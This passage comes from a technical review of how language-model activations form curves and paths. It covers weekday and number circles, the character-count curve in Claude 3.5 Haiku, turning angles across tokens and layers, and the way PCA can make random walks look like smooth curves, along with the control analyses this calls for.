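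Another test measures how well the language model works with reconstructed activations. The researchers mixed each activation with an equal weight of noise, used the diffusion model to remove the noise, and put the result back into the language model. Its prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder. But the noisy vector still has as many entries as the original, so this doesn't test compression to a short code.

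The best linear denoiser, which uses only the mean and covariance, would be a useful control here. When signal and noise have equal weight, it multiplies z₀ + ε along each principal direction by λ/(λ + 1), where λ is the variance of the standardised activations in that direction. If the diffusion model reconstructs activations much better than this, it must have learned something beyond the covariance, though that could be clusters instead of curves.

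Luo and colleagues also use the diffusion model to correct steered activations, by adding noise to them and then removing it. At a given level of fluency, the text generated with corrected activations expressed the target concept more strongly. This suggests that strong steering pushes activations into regions that are rare in the language model's normal activity. A flat Gaussian distribution also has low-density regions, so the improvement doesn't require the activations to be curved.

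### Small local curvature

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) tries to measure curvature directly. The paper analyses six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using about 1,800 activations per layer. The activations have 768 to 2,048 entries, but in every model the highest Two-NN estimate of intrinsic dimension across layers was between 19 and 22. The true dimension could be higher, since every estimator that Altan and colleagues tested on artificial data failed above about 20 dimensions.

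If activations have an intrinsic dimension near 20, a nonlinear model could be more compact than PCA, but an autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck would have to discard most of the ways activations vary.

Mabrok measures curvature by running PCA on the nearest neighbours of each activation and computing the share of their variance that lies outside the leading components. The values were around 10⁻⁵ at every layer, and Mabrok concludes that the surface is locally close to flat. Doubling the length of every activation would not change these values, because each is a share of the variance in its own neighbourhood. But the share also depends on neighbourhood size, so it doesn't measure curvature alone.

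This dependence is strong on a circle. For a short arc with half-angle a, in radians, about a²/15 of the variance lies outside the leading component. That is 1.8 per cent for a 60-degree arc and 0.018 per cent for a 6-degree arc. The share falls to 0.001 per cent (10⁻⁵) only when the arc covers about 1.4 degrees.

The neighbourhoods in this experiment are unlikely to be that small. If 1,800 points evenly fill a 20-dimensional ball, the nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is typically about two thirds of the way to the edge. A neighbourhood of several points would cover much of the cloud, and ordinary noise in the remaining hundreds of dimensions should produce a share far above 10⁻⁵.

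The low values may therefore have another cause. PCA on m points explains all the variance once it keeps m − 1 components, so the values would be near zero for any data if the neighbourhoods were small relative to the number of components. A few outlier coordinates could also produce low values if they supplied nearly all the variance in each neighbourhood. Mabrok's description of the experiment omits the number of neighbours and the number of leading components, so it is hard to judge between these explanations.

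Low local curvature wouldn't rule out a strong bend overall, because every smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Mabrok's second measure, which tracks how far the local flat approximation turns between neighbouring points, is more relevant to the overall shape because small turns can add up. The paper reports that this measure stays bounded at every layer. Sampling error also affects the estimates, because a 20-dimensional plane fitted to a small number of noisy neighbours would turn from point to point even if the surface were flat.

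## Curves traced by single concepts in language models

Studies of a whole layer mix thousands of concepts, which makes their results on curvature hard to interpret. Curves are clearer when researchers study one concept at a time. They usually pick a concept with many possible values, such as the day of the week, and average the activations for each value over many texts. This cancels most of the differences between the texts and leaves one point per value. In several cases these points form a circle, a helix or a more twisted curve.

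### Days and months

Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles without specifying which concepts to look for. They started from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. If a language model stores a concept on a circle, the dictionary tends to contain many directions spread around the circle, because the autoencoder can then rebuild each point from a few nearby directions. Neighbouring directions are similar, so grouping the dictionary by cosine similarity should put the whole circle in one group.

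The researchers sorted the features in the dictionary for GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and applied PCA. At layer 7, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle, usually in the second and third components. The first component reflected how strongly the concept was present, so the whole shape was more like a cone. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. When the researchers ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 groups by how poorly they split into simpler features, days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. The researchers couldn't explain why they had found so few other interpretable examples.

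GPT-2 has the weekday circle but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is", so a model can have the circle without being able to use it for weekday arithmetic. Llama 3 8B got 29 right and Mistral 7B got 31. On the equivalent month questions, Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 right and Mistral 7B got 125.

In these two larger models, Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affects the answer. They took the top five principal components at the day's token and fitted a plane in which the days lie on a unit circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

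The plane therefore carries the information about which day it is. But the replacements used only the seven day positions, so they don't show that the arcs between the days mean anything. The fitted plane is also weak evidence of a circle, because five components give enough freedom to arrange seven averages in nearly any way. The top two components are better evidence, because the days and months form circles there even though PCA doesn't use the labels.

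Olah's test for a real curve requires times of day to fill the gaps between the weekdays. Engels and colleagues saw hints of this in Mistral, where "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B with 22 clock times. Clock time had its own axis, nearly perpendicular (88 degrees) to the plane of the weekday circle. Changing the clock time moved each day around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days about as far.

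Activations for sentences that are uncertain between two days don't fill the arcs either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", Gupta and colleagues found that activations stayed near one day's angle and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. At even odds, the activations were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

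In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday spread widely. Their typical distance from the day's average was 0.65 times the circle's radius, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues swapped each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving an eighth of the original variance. Most of the spread therefore came from the context shifting all seven days together.

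The weekday circle looks like seven clusters arranged in a ring, and steering around it from an early layer changes the output in steps. This pattern may be specific to weekdays, which are discrete. Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more elaborate curve for numbers in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each number a with the coordinates

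a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first coordinate rises steadily, and each cosine and sine pair completes a circle every T numbers, so the curve is a kind of helix. It spans nine dimensions, or eight if we include only whole numbers, because the sine with period 2 is then always zero. Kantamneni and Tegmark also intervened on the helix and concluded that the models use it for addition and subtraction.

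Circles are useful for addition because adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. These sum to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, where 5, the last digit of 15, is located. The model can't add the angles by adding the vectors, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β contains products, which require a nonlinear step.

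Month arithmetic seems to use the same number circles. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is four months after June?" by ordinary addition. The model adds 6 and 4 using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, even though a calendar repeats every 12 months. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier interventions on the month circle, because moving June to another month in an early layer could change the number that later layers add.

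### The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line along a curve, which researchers have followed further through a model's computation than any other single-concept curve. The model needs this count to predict line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. It must infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line and determine whether the next word will fit, although its input contains only tokens. When the researchers wrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters, the model predicted the breaks well by the third line.

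They found the curve without setting out to look for one. Their first attempts with probes failed, partly because they hadn't realised that the model tracks line width and character count separately. They then examined which dictionary features contributed to a line break in one example. One feature was active when the line had about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. They plotted every feature's average activity against the character count and found ten with smooth, overlapping ranges. Usually two were active at once, which suggested that the ten covered a single curve. When they averaged the layer 2 activations for each count, they got the twisting curve described earlier, which lies mostly in six dimensions.

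Classifiers trained to identify the count from activations after layer 1 were typically off by five characters. Activations for neighbouring counts must therefore overlap, so gaps like those between the weekdays are unlikely here.

Two interventions showed that the six-dimensional subspace affects the model's line-break predictions. Removing the leading components in an early layer greatly worsened predictions when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. For a line of 42 characters, replacing the activation within the six dimensions with the average for other character counts was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Neither test shows that the curve's bend itself affects the predictions, because the first removes a flat subspace and the second only inserts points from the curve.

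Attention heads provide better evidence. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and key vectors from earlier tokens, then attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. Here the query contains the current character count, and the key at an earlier line break contains the width of that line. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine similarity between the best-matching count and width directions is only about 0.25 before the rotation, but close to 1 in the head's own coordinates.

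Comparing a character count i with a width k takes more than one dimension. If each were a position on a straight line, the product i × k would keep growing with the count and have no peak at the right place. If they are instead at angles ωi and ωk on a circle, a head that rotates one of them by ωε computes cos(ω(k − i − ε)), which is largest when k = i + ε, that is, when ε characters remain. Dimensions beyond the circle's two make the peak sharper. On a circle that turns once in 150 characters, the dot product falls from 1 to 0.98 when the count is five characters off. Adding circles that turn two and three times, with all three weighted equally, lowers it to 0.90.

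A single boundary head's output can be almost the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Each head's output varies mostly along a line, but the sum of these outputs traces a curve that covers the whole range evenly. Two components capture 92 per cent of the sum's variance.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranks a true line break above another token 91 per cent of the time.

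Five attention heads in the first layer together produce the curve. Each head's output lies roughly along a straight line, but the heads respond over different parts of the line of text. As the count grows, the sum of their outputs therefore moves mainly in one direction and then mainly in another, which makes the curve bend. Heads in the next layer make the estimate of the count more precise.

Some of the heads also attend to "@@", a marker used in records of code changes. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into ordinary prose, it diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break prediction. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

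### The same count in Llama 3.1 8B

Todd and colleagues found a simpler version of the curve in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 5, three principal components capture 96.8 per cent of the variance of the 150 averages. Two of them trace one turn in about 155 characters, and the third rises almost steadily. Removing all three raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect.

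The researchers then tried to improve the model by training only its geometry. They added a small set of weights to the first six layers and trained them to move the average for each count towards an ideal helix. Although this training never scored the model's predictions, the average line break error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the same text reduced it to 4.6.

This looks like strong support for the helix until we compare it with other training targets.

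| Training target at layer 5 | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The count as a single number | 7.9 |
| Circle without the rising coordinate | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| The model's own averages, spread further apart | 9.0 |
| Ideal helix in three random directions | 10.6 |

Training the model to represent the count as a single number gives 90 per cent of the improvement, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the curve. Todd and colleagues also copied the trained model's three helix coordinates into the original model, and the error fell only to 12.9. They had to copy 1,024 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions to recover about two thirds of the improvement at that layer, so the training must have changed a lot outside the helix.

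Todd and colleagues trained probes to find the helix directions. At the widths used in training, removing those directions had little effect, but removing the three principal components had a large effect. The components must therefore carry useful information that the fitted helix misses, so the damage from removing them can't be attributed to the helix alone.

The evidence for curves is somewhat stronger in month arithmetic. Training Llama on ideal number circles raised its accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, while training it on evenly spaced points on a line raised it to 60.5 per cent. But training only on the coordinate with period 2, which records whether a number is odd or even, gave about 63 per cent, and that target isn't a curve because it has only two positions. Results for the circles and the line varied by about four percentage points between training runs.

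### Why concepts form curves

One explanation for these curves is that the model has a limited number of dimensions. It has to keep many values distinguishable, but giving each of 150 character counts its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. Putting them all on a single line would use only one dimension but place them close together. If no vector can be longer than 1, 150 evenly spaced points are only 0.013 apart on a line and 0.042 apart on a circle. A curve that combines three circles, going around them once, twice and three times, raises the spacing to 0.090 and uses only six dimensions.

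This extra spacing produces ripples in the cosine similarity between points. On the six-dimensional curve, the similarity falls to −0.44 for points a fifth of a turn apart, then climbs back to zero at a third of a turn. Gurnee and colleagues found the same rebound, which they call ringing, in the character count vectors. They reproduced it in a simulation with 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled the rest. In three dimensions, the points settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball. Modell and colleagues had seen similar shapes for colours, dates and years.

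The space argument explains why a curve bends, but not why Tuesday ends up next to Wednesday. Researchers look to the statistics of text to explain this ordering. Modell and colleagues propose that the cosine similarity between the vectors for two values of a concept reflects how close those values are. *Symmetry in Language Statistics Shapes the Geometry of Model Representations* (Karkada and colleagues, 2026) traces the shapes to regularities in how words occur together. For example, how often two months appear together may depend mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

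We can see how this produces a circle by representing the days of the week as seven vectors of length one. Suppose neighbouring days have a dot product of 0.5 and all other pairs have a dot product of zero. Because the similarity depends only on the gap between days, the principal components are waves around the week, as they were for evenly spaced neurons in the brain. The first two components put the days in order on a circle and explain 65 per cent of the variance. Four components explain 96 per cent, and six explain all of it.

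Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, likewise find that correlations in the training data can produce circular arrangements. If so, a model can learn a circle before it has a use for one, which would explain why GPT-2 has a weekday circle but can't do weekday arithmetic. It also means that finding a circle is only weak evidence of how the model computes its answers.

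### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

Sparse autoencoders describe a curve in overlapping pieces. In Claude, each of the ten character count features covers one range of counts, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. For counts between the centres of two ranges, the autoencoder combines the directions of the two features. The resulting curve closely follows the 150 averages, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

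The kinks appear because mixing two fixed directions can only produce points in a plane. Suppose we place ten directions evenly around the six-dimensional curve from the last example. At the point on the curve halfway between two neighbours, the best mixture of their directions recovers 96 per cent of the vector's squared length, and the rest lies outside their plane. More directions would reduce the error but split the concept into more pieces.

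Gurnee and colleagues found nearly the same ranges with dictionaries of three different sizes, so the division into ranges isn't arbitrary. But a researcher who looks at one feature at a time sees ten separate detectors and can easily miss the single quantity behind them. Grouping features by similarity can help even when the two ends of the curve have little in common, because a chain of similar features connects them.

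Supervised multidimensional scaling starts from a proposed shape. Ordinary multidimensional scaling takes a table of distances, such as those between cities, and finds points that match them. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias and colleagues (2026) use distances between labels, which depend on the proposed shape. For days of the week, Monday and Sunday are six steps apart on a line but one step apart on a circle. For each shape, the method finds the linear projection of the activations that best matches these distances, so researchers can compare a line, a circle and separate clusters with the same score.

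This is more rigorous than judging a PCA plot by eye, but the researcher has to know the labels and suggest the shapes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear projection can also usually put the averages for seven days on a circle in any order, including a shuffled week. Testing it on new sentences about the same seven days wouldn't reveal this. For a concept like the character count, a better check is to fit the projection on even counts and see whether the odd counts fall between them.

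### What these curves mean for PCA

PCA can display all of these curves with a handful of components, so an autoencoder has an advantage only with shorter codes.

| Curve | Model | Components for PCA | Numbers for an ideal autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday circle | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 2 for the circle, at most 6 for the seven averages | 1 for the seven averages, 2 for a complete loop |
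| Number helix | Three models, including Llama 3.1 8B | 9, or 8 for whole numbers | 1 |
| Character count | Claude 3.5 Haiku, layer 2 | 6 for 95% of the variance | 1 |
| Character count | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | 3 for 96.8% of the variance | 1 |

For the character count in Claude, the autoencoder has clear room to improve on PCA with codes of one to five numbers. With six, it can gain at most the 5 per cent of the variance that PCA leaves unexplained. In Llama, it has clear room to improve only with codes of one or two numbers. The seven weekday averages are too few for a useful test.

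These component counts describe averages for one concept. A single activation combines many concepts, and their dimensions add up. If an activation contained 100 independent curves like the one for Claude's character count, PCA would need about 600 components and an ideal autoencoder about 100 numbers. The autoencoder would still be six times more compact, but a code of two or three numbers would miss nearly all of the curves.

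To find such a curve with a small bottleneck, a researcher therefore has to isolate the concept first, for example by taking deltas between texts that differ only in that concept. If every delta starts from the same reference value, such as a count of 1, the deltas trace the original curve shifted by a constant rather than spreading over a surface, so PCA needs as many components as before.

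## Paths across layers and tokens

The points on a concept's curve come from many texts. A single text also produces paths across its tokens and through the layers. Researchers have found smooth-looking paths of both kinds. These are easy to misread, because a long path that changes direction at random at every step can also look smooth after PCA.

### The turning angle

Let x₁, x₂, … be the activations along a path, and let vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ be the step from one to the next, which is a delta. The turning angle is the angle between successive steps:

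cₖ = arccos( vₖ₊₁ · vₖ / (‖vₖ₊₁‖ ‖vₖ‖) )

The angle between consecutive steps of a path is 0 degrees on a straight line, 10 degrees on a circle sampled at 36 evenly spaced points, and 180 degrees where the path reverses direction.

Two independent steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In 1,600 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically within 0.025 of zero, so the angle is usually within a degree or two of 90. A random walk takes an independent step each time and therefore turns by about 90 degrees at every point, so a large angle alone is not evidence of a smooth curve.

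The angle is even larger if the activations are independent, because successive steps share an activation, so they are negatively correlated. If the activations have total variance s, the dot product of two successive steps averages −s and each step has an average squared length of 2s. The cosine is therefore about −1/2 and the angle about 120 degrees.

A smooth curve can also produce large angles when its points are noisy. Adding the noise from the earlier example, with variance 0.01 in each of 100 dimensions, to the circle with 36 points raises the average angle from 10 degrees to about 119, because the noise in each step is much longer than the step along the circle.

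### Straightening across a sentence

*Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023) takes this measure from research on vision. Hénaff and colleagues had proposed that the visual system straightens the path of successive video frames so that it can predict the next one by extending a line. Hosseini and Fedorenko tested this idea on 8,408 sentences in the 48-layer GPT2-XL. The average angle fell by about 8 degrees, from a little under 120 in the early layers to around 110 in the middle ones. An untrained copy of the model showed no systematic change, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the drop.

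The drop was larger in bigger models and grew with the amount of training text up to about 100 million words. Hosseini and Fedorenko also gave GPT2-XL the first three tokens of a sentence and had it generate the next seven. The resulting paths were straighter than those of the original human sentences.

The hypothesis is that a model predicts the next activation by extending the path in a straight line. This is hard to accept for the activation as a whole, because with an angle of 110 degrees between consecutive steps, each step partly reverses the one before. If all steps are equally long, extending the last step misses the next activation by 1.64 step lengths, while assuming no movement misses it by one. A model could still extrapolate within a few directions in which the path is straighter, but the average angle wouldn't reveal this.

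The drop could also arise because context changes slowly. Suppose each activation keeps a fraction φ of the previous one and adds an independent part. The cosine between successive steps is then −(1 − φ)/2, so the angle falls from 120 degrees when φ is 0 to 90 when φ is 1. An average of 110 degrees corresponds to a φ of about 0.32. In this model the activations carry over some context, but the path has no consistent direction. Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge that their results fit both explanations and that they hadn't tested the hypothesis causally.

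In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in Gemma-2-27B with a stricter control. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, most of the straightening disappeared. They also gave the model random walks over a six-by-six grid in which each position stood for a common word. More context made the paths straighter and improved the model's predictions of which words could come next. Across five context lengths, straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the model's scores for valid next words, but any two quantities that rise steadily with context would correlate strongly over five points.

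Other tasks didn't follow this pattern. When the prompt contained worked examples, such as countries and their capitals, the path through the fixed "A:" before each answer became straighter with every example, but the path through the answers didn't. In a set of riddles, extra examples made the answer path less straight. Straightening therefore isn't a general sign that a model has learned a task from its context.

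King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared recent turning angles with the entropy of the next-token prediction, a measure of how uncertain the model is. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so these angles account for at most about 2 per cent of the variance in entropy.

King and colleagues then pushed single activations by a fifth of a step length. When the pushes lay in the plane of the two most recent steps, those that increased the angle also tended to increase the entropy. Pushes in random directions showed no reliable relationship between angle and entropy, and King and colleagues conclude that entropy depends on bends along the path specifically. But we would expect the result for random pushes in any case, because a small push changes the angle mainly through its component in that plane.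 In GPT2-XL, that component accounts for only about 1/800 of a random push's squared length, and the rest of the push can still change the entropy and hide any relationship. The result within the plane is more informative, although the plane also reflects the differences between the last few words, which could affect entropy for reasons unrelated to the bend.

King and colleagues also trained small models with a penalty on turning. These models had slightly lower entropy and about the same validation loss.

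Other measurements suggest the path's direction doesn't last. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, fitted a line to the activations of three successive words and computed the absolute cosine between that line and later steps. In the middle layer of GPT-2, this cosine was 0.44 for the next step and 0.10 for the step after that. Barenholtz compares both with a chance level of 0.029, the average for independent vectors in 768 dimensions.

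That baseline is too low for the next step, because that step shares a point with the fitted line. Independent activations would give a cosine of −0.50, and taking the absolute value hides the minus sign. With a line fitted to five words, independent activations would give 0.45, more than the measured 0.39. The next-step figures are therefore no evidence that the path keeps its direction. The later figure of 0.10 is above chance, but random steps spread evenly over 64 dimensions would also produce it. How far a word fell from the extended line did help predict human reading times, though the effect was small in ordinary stories.

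Averages over whole sentences can also hide changes within them. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports that paths briefly straighten at the last word of a sentence, both across tokens and across layers, and that the steps between tokens are largest as the next sentence begins.

### Slowly changing context and the paths of stories

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied how much of an activation the preceding text explains. They ran PCA on up to 100 preceding activations and projected the current one onto the components, which captured up to about 80 per cent of its variance. Part of that figure could come from a few directions that dominate activations whatever the text.

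They also found that the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position rises steadily with distance from the start of the text. In artificial data whose statistics don't depend on position, it stayed nearly constant. A code long enough for the tenth token may therefore be too short for the five-hundredth, so comparisons of PCA and autoencoders should report results by position.

Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part they can predict from earlier tokens and a part that is new. King and colleagues describe the predictable part as tracing smooth paths. Some smoothness is likely because the method combines many earlier activations, and neighbouring tokens share some of the same ones. For example, if we average 100 independent activations at a time, moving the window by one token shifts the average by only about a seventh of its typical distance from the overall mean,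 so a plot of the averages looks continuous.

*Stories in Space* (2026) describes a model's state partway through a story as a probability distribution over concepts, in this case emotions, so that reading the story traces a path through a "conceptual belief space". Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* illustrates the idea with Llama 3.1 8B. After each sentence of a story, the researchers asked the model to score six emotions from 0 to 10. They separately recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence without asking for scores, fitted a surface to these activations, and drew each story as a path along it.

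The scores make these paths easier to interpret than a turning angle. But a path drawn on a fitted surface can't show how far the activations are from that surface. Each activation also depends on all the earlier sentences, so some continuity is inevitable. Shuffling the sentences in the same stories would show how much of a path's shape depends on the plot, but Goodfire's post doesn't include such a control.

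### Near-linear steps between layers

Paths through the layers have built-in continuity because each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. In 2024, Razzhigaev and colleagues reported that activations in adjacent layers were almost perfectly related by a linear map, with a similarity score of 0.99 out of 1.

The residual connection inflates such scores. Suppose a layer's output is a tenth as long as the incoming activation and perpendicular to it. Copying the incoming activation then captures 99 per cent of the next activation's squared length, even if the layer's output is a highly nonlinear function of its input.

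In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) compared a linear map with copying. They recorded the activations of the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B on 100 exam questions from each of 57 subjects. For each subject, they fitted a single matrix to predict the next layer's activation from the current one at every depth. The matrix explained around 99 per cent of what they call variance between about the third and 33rd layers, but none at the first transition and 73 per cent at the last.

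These percentages measure error against the length of the next activation instead of its distance from the mean. A large vector shared by all activations would therefore raise the percentages, as it does when researchers don't centre deltas before PCA.

On five subjects, the matrix had an average error of 0.190 of the next activation's length, compared with 0.245 for copying the current activation. The error from copying is the delta itself, so going by these averages, the matrix explains only about 40 per cent of the delta's squared length (1 − (0.190/0.245)² ≈ 0.40). The layers look almost linear mainly because they change the activation so little.

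Kayal and Dashti also tried a nonlinear kernel method, whose best error was 0.64, and they conclude that a linear map is sufficient. But the kernel method fitted the data badly, doing much worse than copying, so its failure is weak evidence that a better nonlinear model couldn't explain the remaining 60 per cent.

A path across layers can curve even if the map between layers is exactly linear. For example, rotating a vector by 10 degrees at every layer is linear, and after 36 layers the vector has traced a full circle. An invertible linear map also can't flatten a curved set of activations, because it preserves both the set's intrinsic dimension and the dimension of its span.

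Deltas between layers also omit the position from which each step starts, so two paths of the same shape in different parts of the space have identical deltas. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) examines how this omission affects the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a linear probe on a single activation picked the right answer 68.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent for a recurrent network that used the deltas across all layers and tokens.

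The paper adds two kinds of information about position to the deltas. One is a coarse region label, obtained by replacing a compressed version of the activations with the nearest entry in a learned list. The other is the activation's direction at six layers. The combined detector chose correct answers up to 12 per cent more often than the delta-only detector on reasoning benchmarks that neither was trained on.

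Restoring the full activation can also lead a detector to rely on the answer's wording. The probe's advantage over the delta reader shrank to 0.9 points on unseen benchmarks. These results don't test for curvature, but they mean that a compact model of deltas can reconstruct every step and still miss information that an activation contains.

### How PCA turns a random walk into a curve

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyzes PCA on a path with no structure, a random walk of n independent steps in a space with many more than n dimensions. Because the steps are nearly perpendicular, the squared distance between two points is proportional to the number of steps between them. These distances determine the shape of the whole path up to rotation, so all such walks have almost the same shape and their PCA projections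 look almost the same.

At step t, the position along the k-th principal component is proportional to cos(πkt/n). For a long walk, the k-th component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or 61 per cent for the first, 15 per cent for the second and 7 per cent for the third. Twelve components together explain 95 per cent. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched the predicted curves.

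A plot of the first two components shows a smooth arch, even though the walk turns by about 90 degrees at every step. If θ = πt/n, the coordinates are proportional to cos θ and cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the points lie on a parabola.

Variants of the walk behave similarly. If the steps have a constant drift, the first component of a long walk follows the drift and the others behave as before. A walk pulled weakly back towards its starting point looks like an ordinary random walk until it reaches a certain distance, then wanders at that distance indefinitely.

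Averaging over texts doesn't remove the effect, because the average of 1,000 independent random walks is another random walk with shorter steps. So a bend in a path of averages, such as the one Fernando and Guitchounts found with both PCA and an autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck, needs to be compared with simulated walks.

Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Shinn (2023) showed that PCA can produce "phantom oscillations", wave-like components from data that don't oscillate. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) conclude more generally that PCA optimises a particular statistical property of the data, which may not match the explanation that looks most natural.

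A bottleneck autoencoder can also give misleading results. On a single random walk, a one-number code could store the time t and decode it to the first three cosine waves, which would explain 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 61 per cent for one-component PCA. The covariance-matched null wouldn't reveal that this gain is an artefact. In the walk, the first coordinate determines the second, but in Gaussian data with the same covariance the two are independent, so the autoencoder should gain much less there. Ordered data therefore need a null that is also ordered.

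Hosseini and colleagues' other measures of straightness have a similar weakness. They computed an effective dimension, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the PCA eigenvalues of a seven-token path, and found that it fell as the context grew. The table gives the values for three simple paths in a high-dimensional space.

| Path | Turning angle | Squared distance between points when the gap doubles | Effective dimension of seven points |
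|---|---|---|---|
| Independent points | 120° | Unchanged | 6 |
| Random walk | 90° | Doubles | 2.3 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 0° | Quadruples | 1 |

A fall in effective dimension could mean that the activations lie closer to a line, or only that each one is more similar to the previous one, as in a random walk. The distances in the third column help distinguish these cases. They are also less sensitive to noise than the turning angle, because independent noise adds the same amount to the squared distance at every gap, and a researcher can subtract it.

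### Controls for ordered data

Shuffling the order of the recorded activations is the simplest control, but it tests very little. PCA ignores order, so the points stay in place and only the line joining them becomes tangled. A random walk would pass this test easily, because its successive points are close together.

Shuffling the steps is more useful for judging a PCA plot. The researcher starts from the same activation and adds the same steps in a random order. The new path has the same step lengths and endpoint but loses any lasting pattern in its direction. If its PCA plot shows the same arch, the arch isn't evidence that the original path curves.

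This control doesn't suit the turning angle. If the activations were independent, the real path would turn by 120 degrees and the shuffled one by about 90, so the real path would seem less straight than chance. Shuffling the input tokens and running the model again, as Hosseini and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Simulated walks can match the real path more closely. Their steps should have the same covariance as the real ones, because a few outlier coordinates can keep random steps from being perpendicular. Each step should also be as long as the real step it replaces. This matters most across layers, where steps often get longer with depth and the last few can dominate PCA. If the real path tends to turn back on itself, as the token paths in GPT2-XL do, the simulated path should too. The researcher then applies the whole analysis, including any autoencoder, to several hundred such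 walks and checks whether the real result is unusual compared with the simulated ones.

The last control is to fit the model to some texts and test it on others. Holding out every second token of the same path isn't enough, because the held-out points lie close to their neighbours and so fall near the same curve. Testing on separate paths largely removes the artefact. If random walks in 4,096 dimensions move equally in all directions, two components fitted to one walk explain only about 0.05 per cent of the variance of another.

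A curve that reappears in new texts is much better evidence of shared structure than one that doesn't, but that structure may have little to do with the texts' meaning. The norm of activations tends to grow with depth in every text, and a model may encode token position the same way in all of them. For paths across tokens, comparing unrelated texts at the same positions would show how much of a curve comes from position alone.

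## How latent interpolation is compared with straight chords

The language model itself produces the path of a text through activation space. Researchers can also construct a path between any two activations and ask whether the points on it resemble real ones. If a and b are the activations, q is the autoencoder's encoder and p is its decoder, there are two obvious candidates, with t running from 0 to 1:

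Chord: c(t) = (1 − t)a + tb

Latent interpolation: g(t) = p((1 − t)q(a) + tq(b))

The chord can also be written as a + t(b − a), so moving along it adds a growing fraction of the delta to a. Latent interpolation encodes both activations, mixes the codes and decodes each mixture. A nonlinear decoder can bend the resulting path, but if the decoder is linear, as in PCA, mixing before decoding gives the same result as mixing afterwards, so the path is the chord between the two reconstructions.

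### The two paths on a circle

Suppose the activations lie on the unit circle and an autoencoder with a one-dimensional bottleneck stores the angle. Interpolating between two codes then interpolates the angle, so the decoded path follows the arc. For points an angle φ apart, the midpoint of the chord is cos(φ/2) from the center, and the arc is φ/(2 sin(φ/2)) times as long as the chord.

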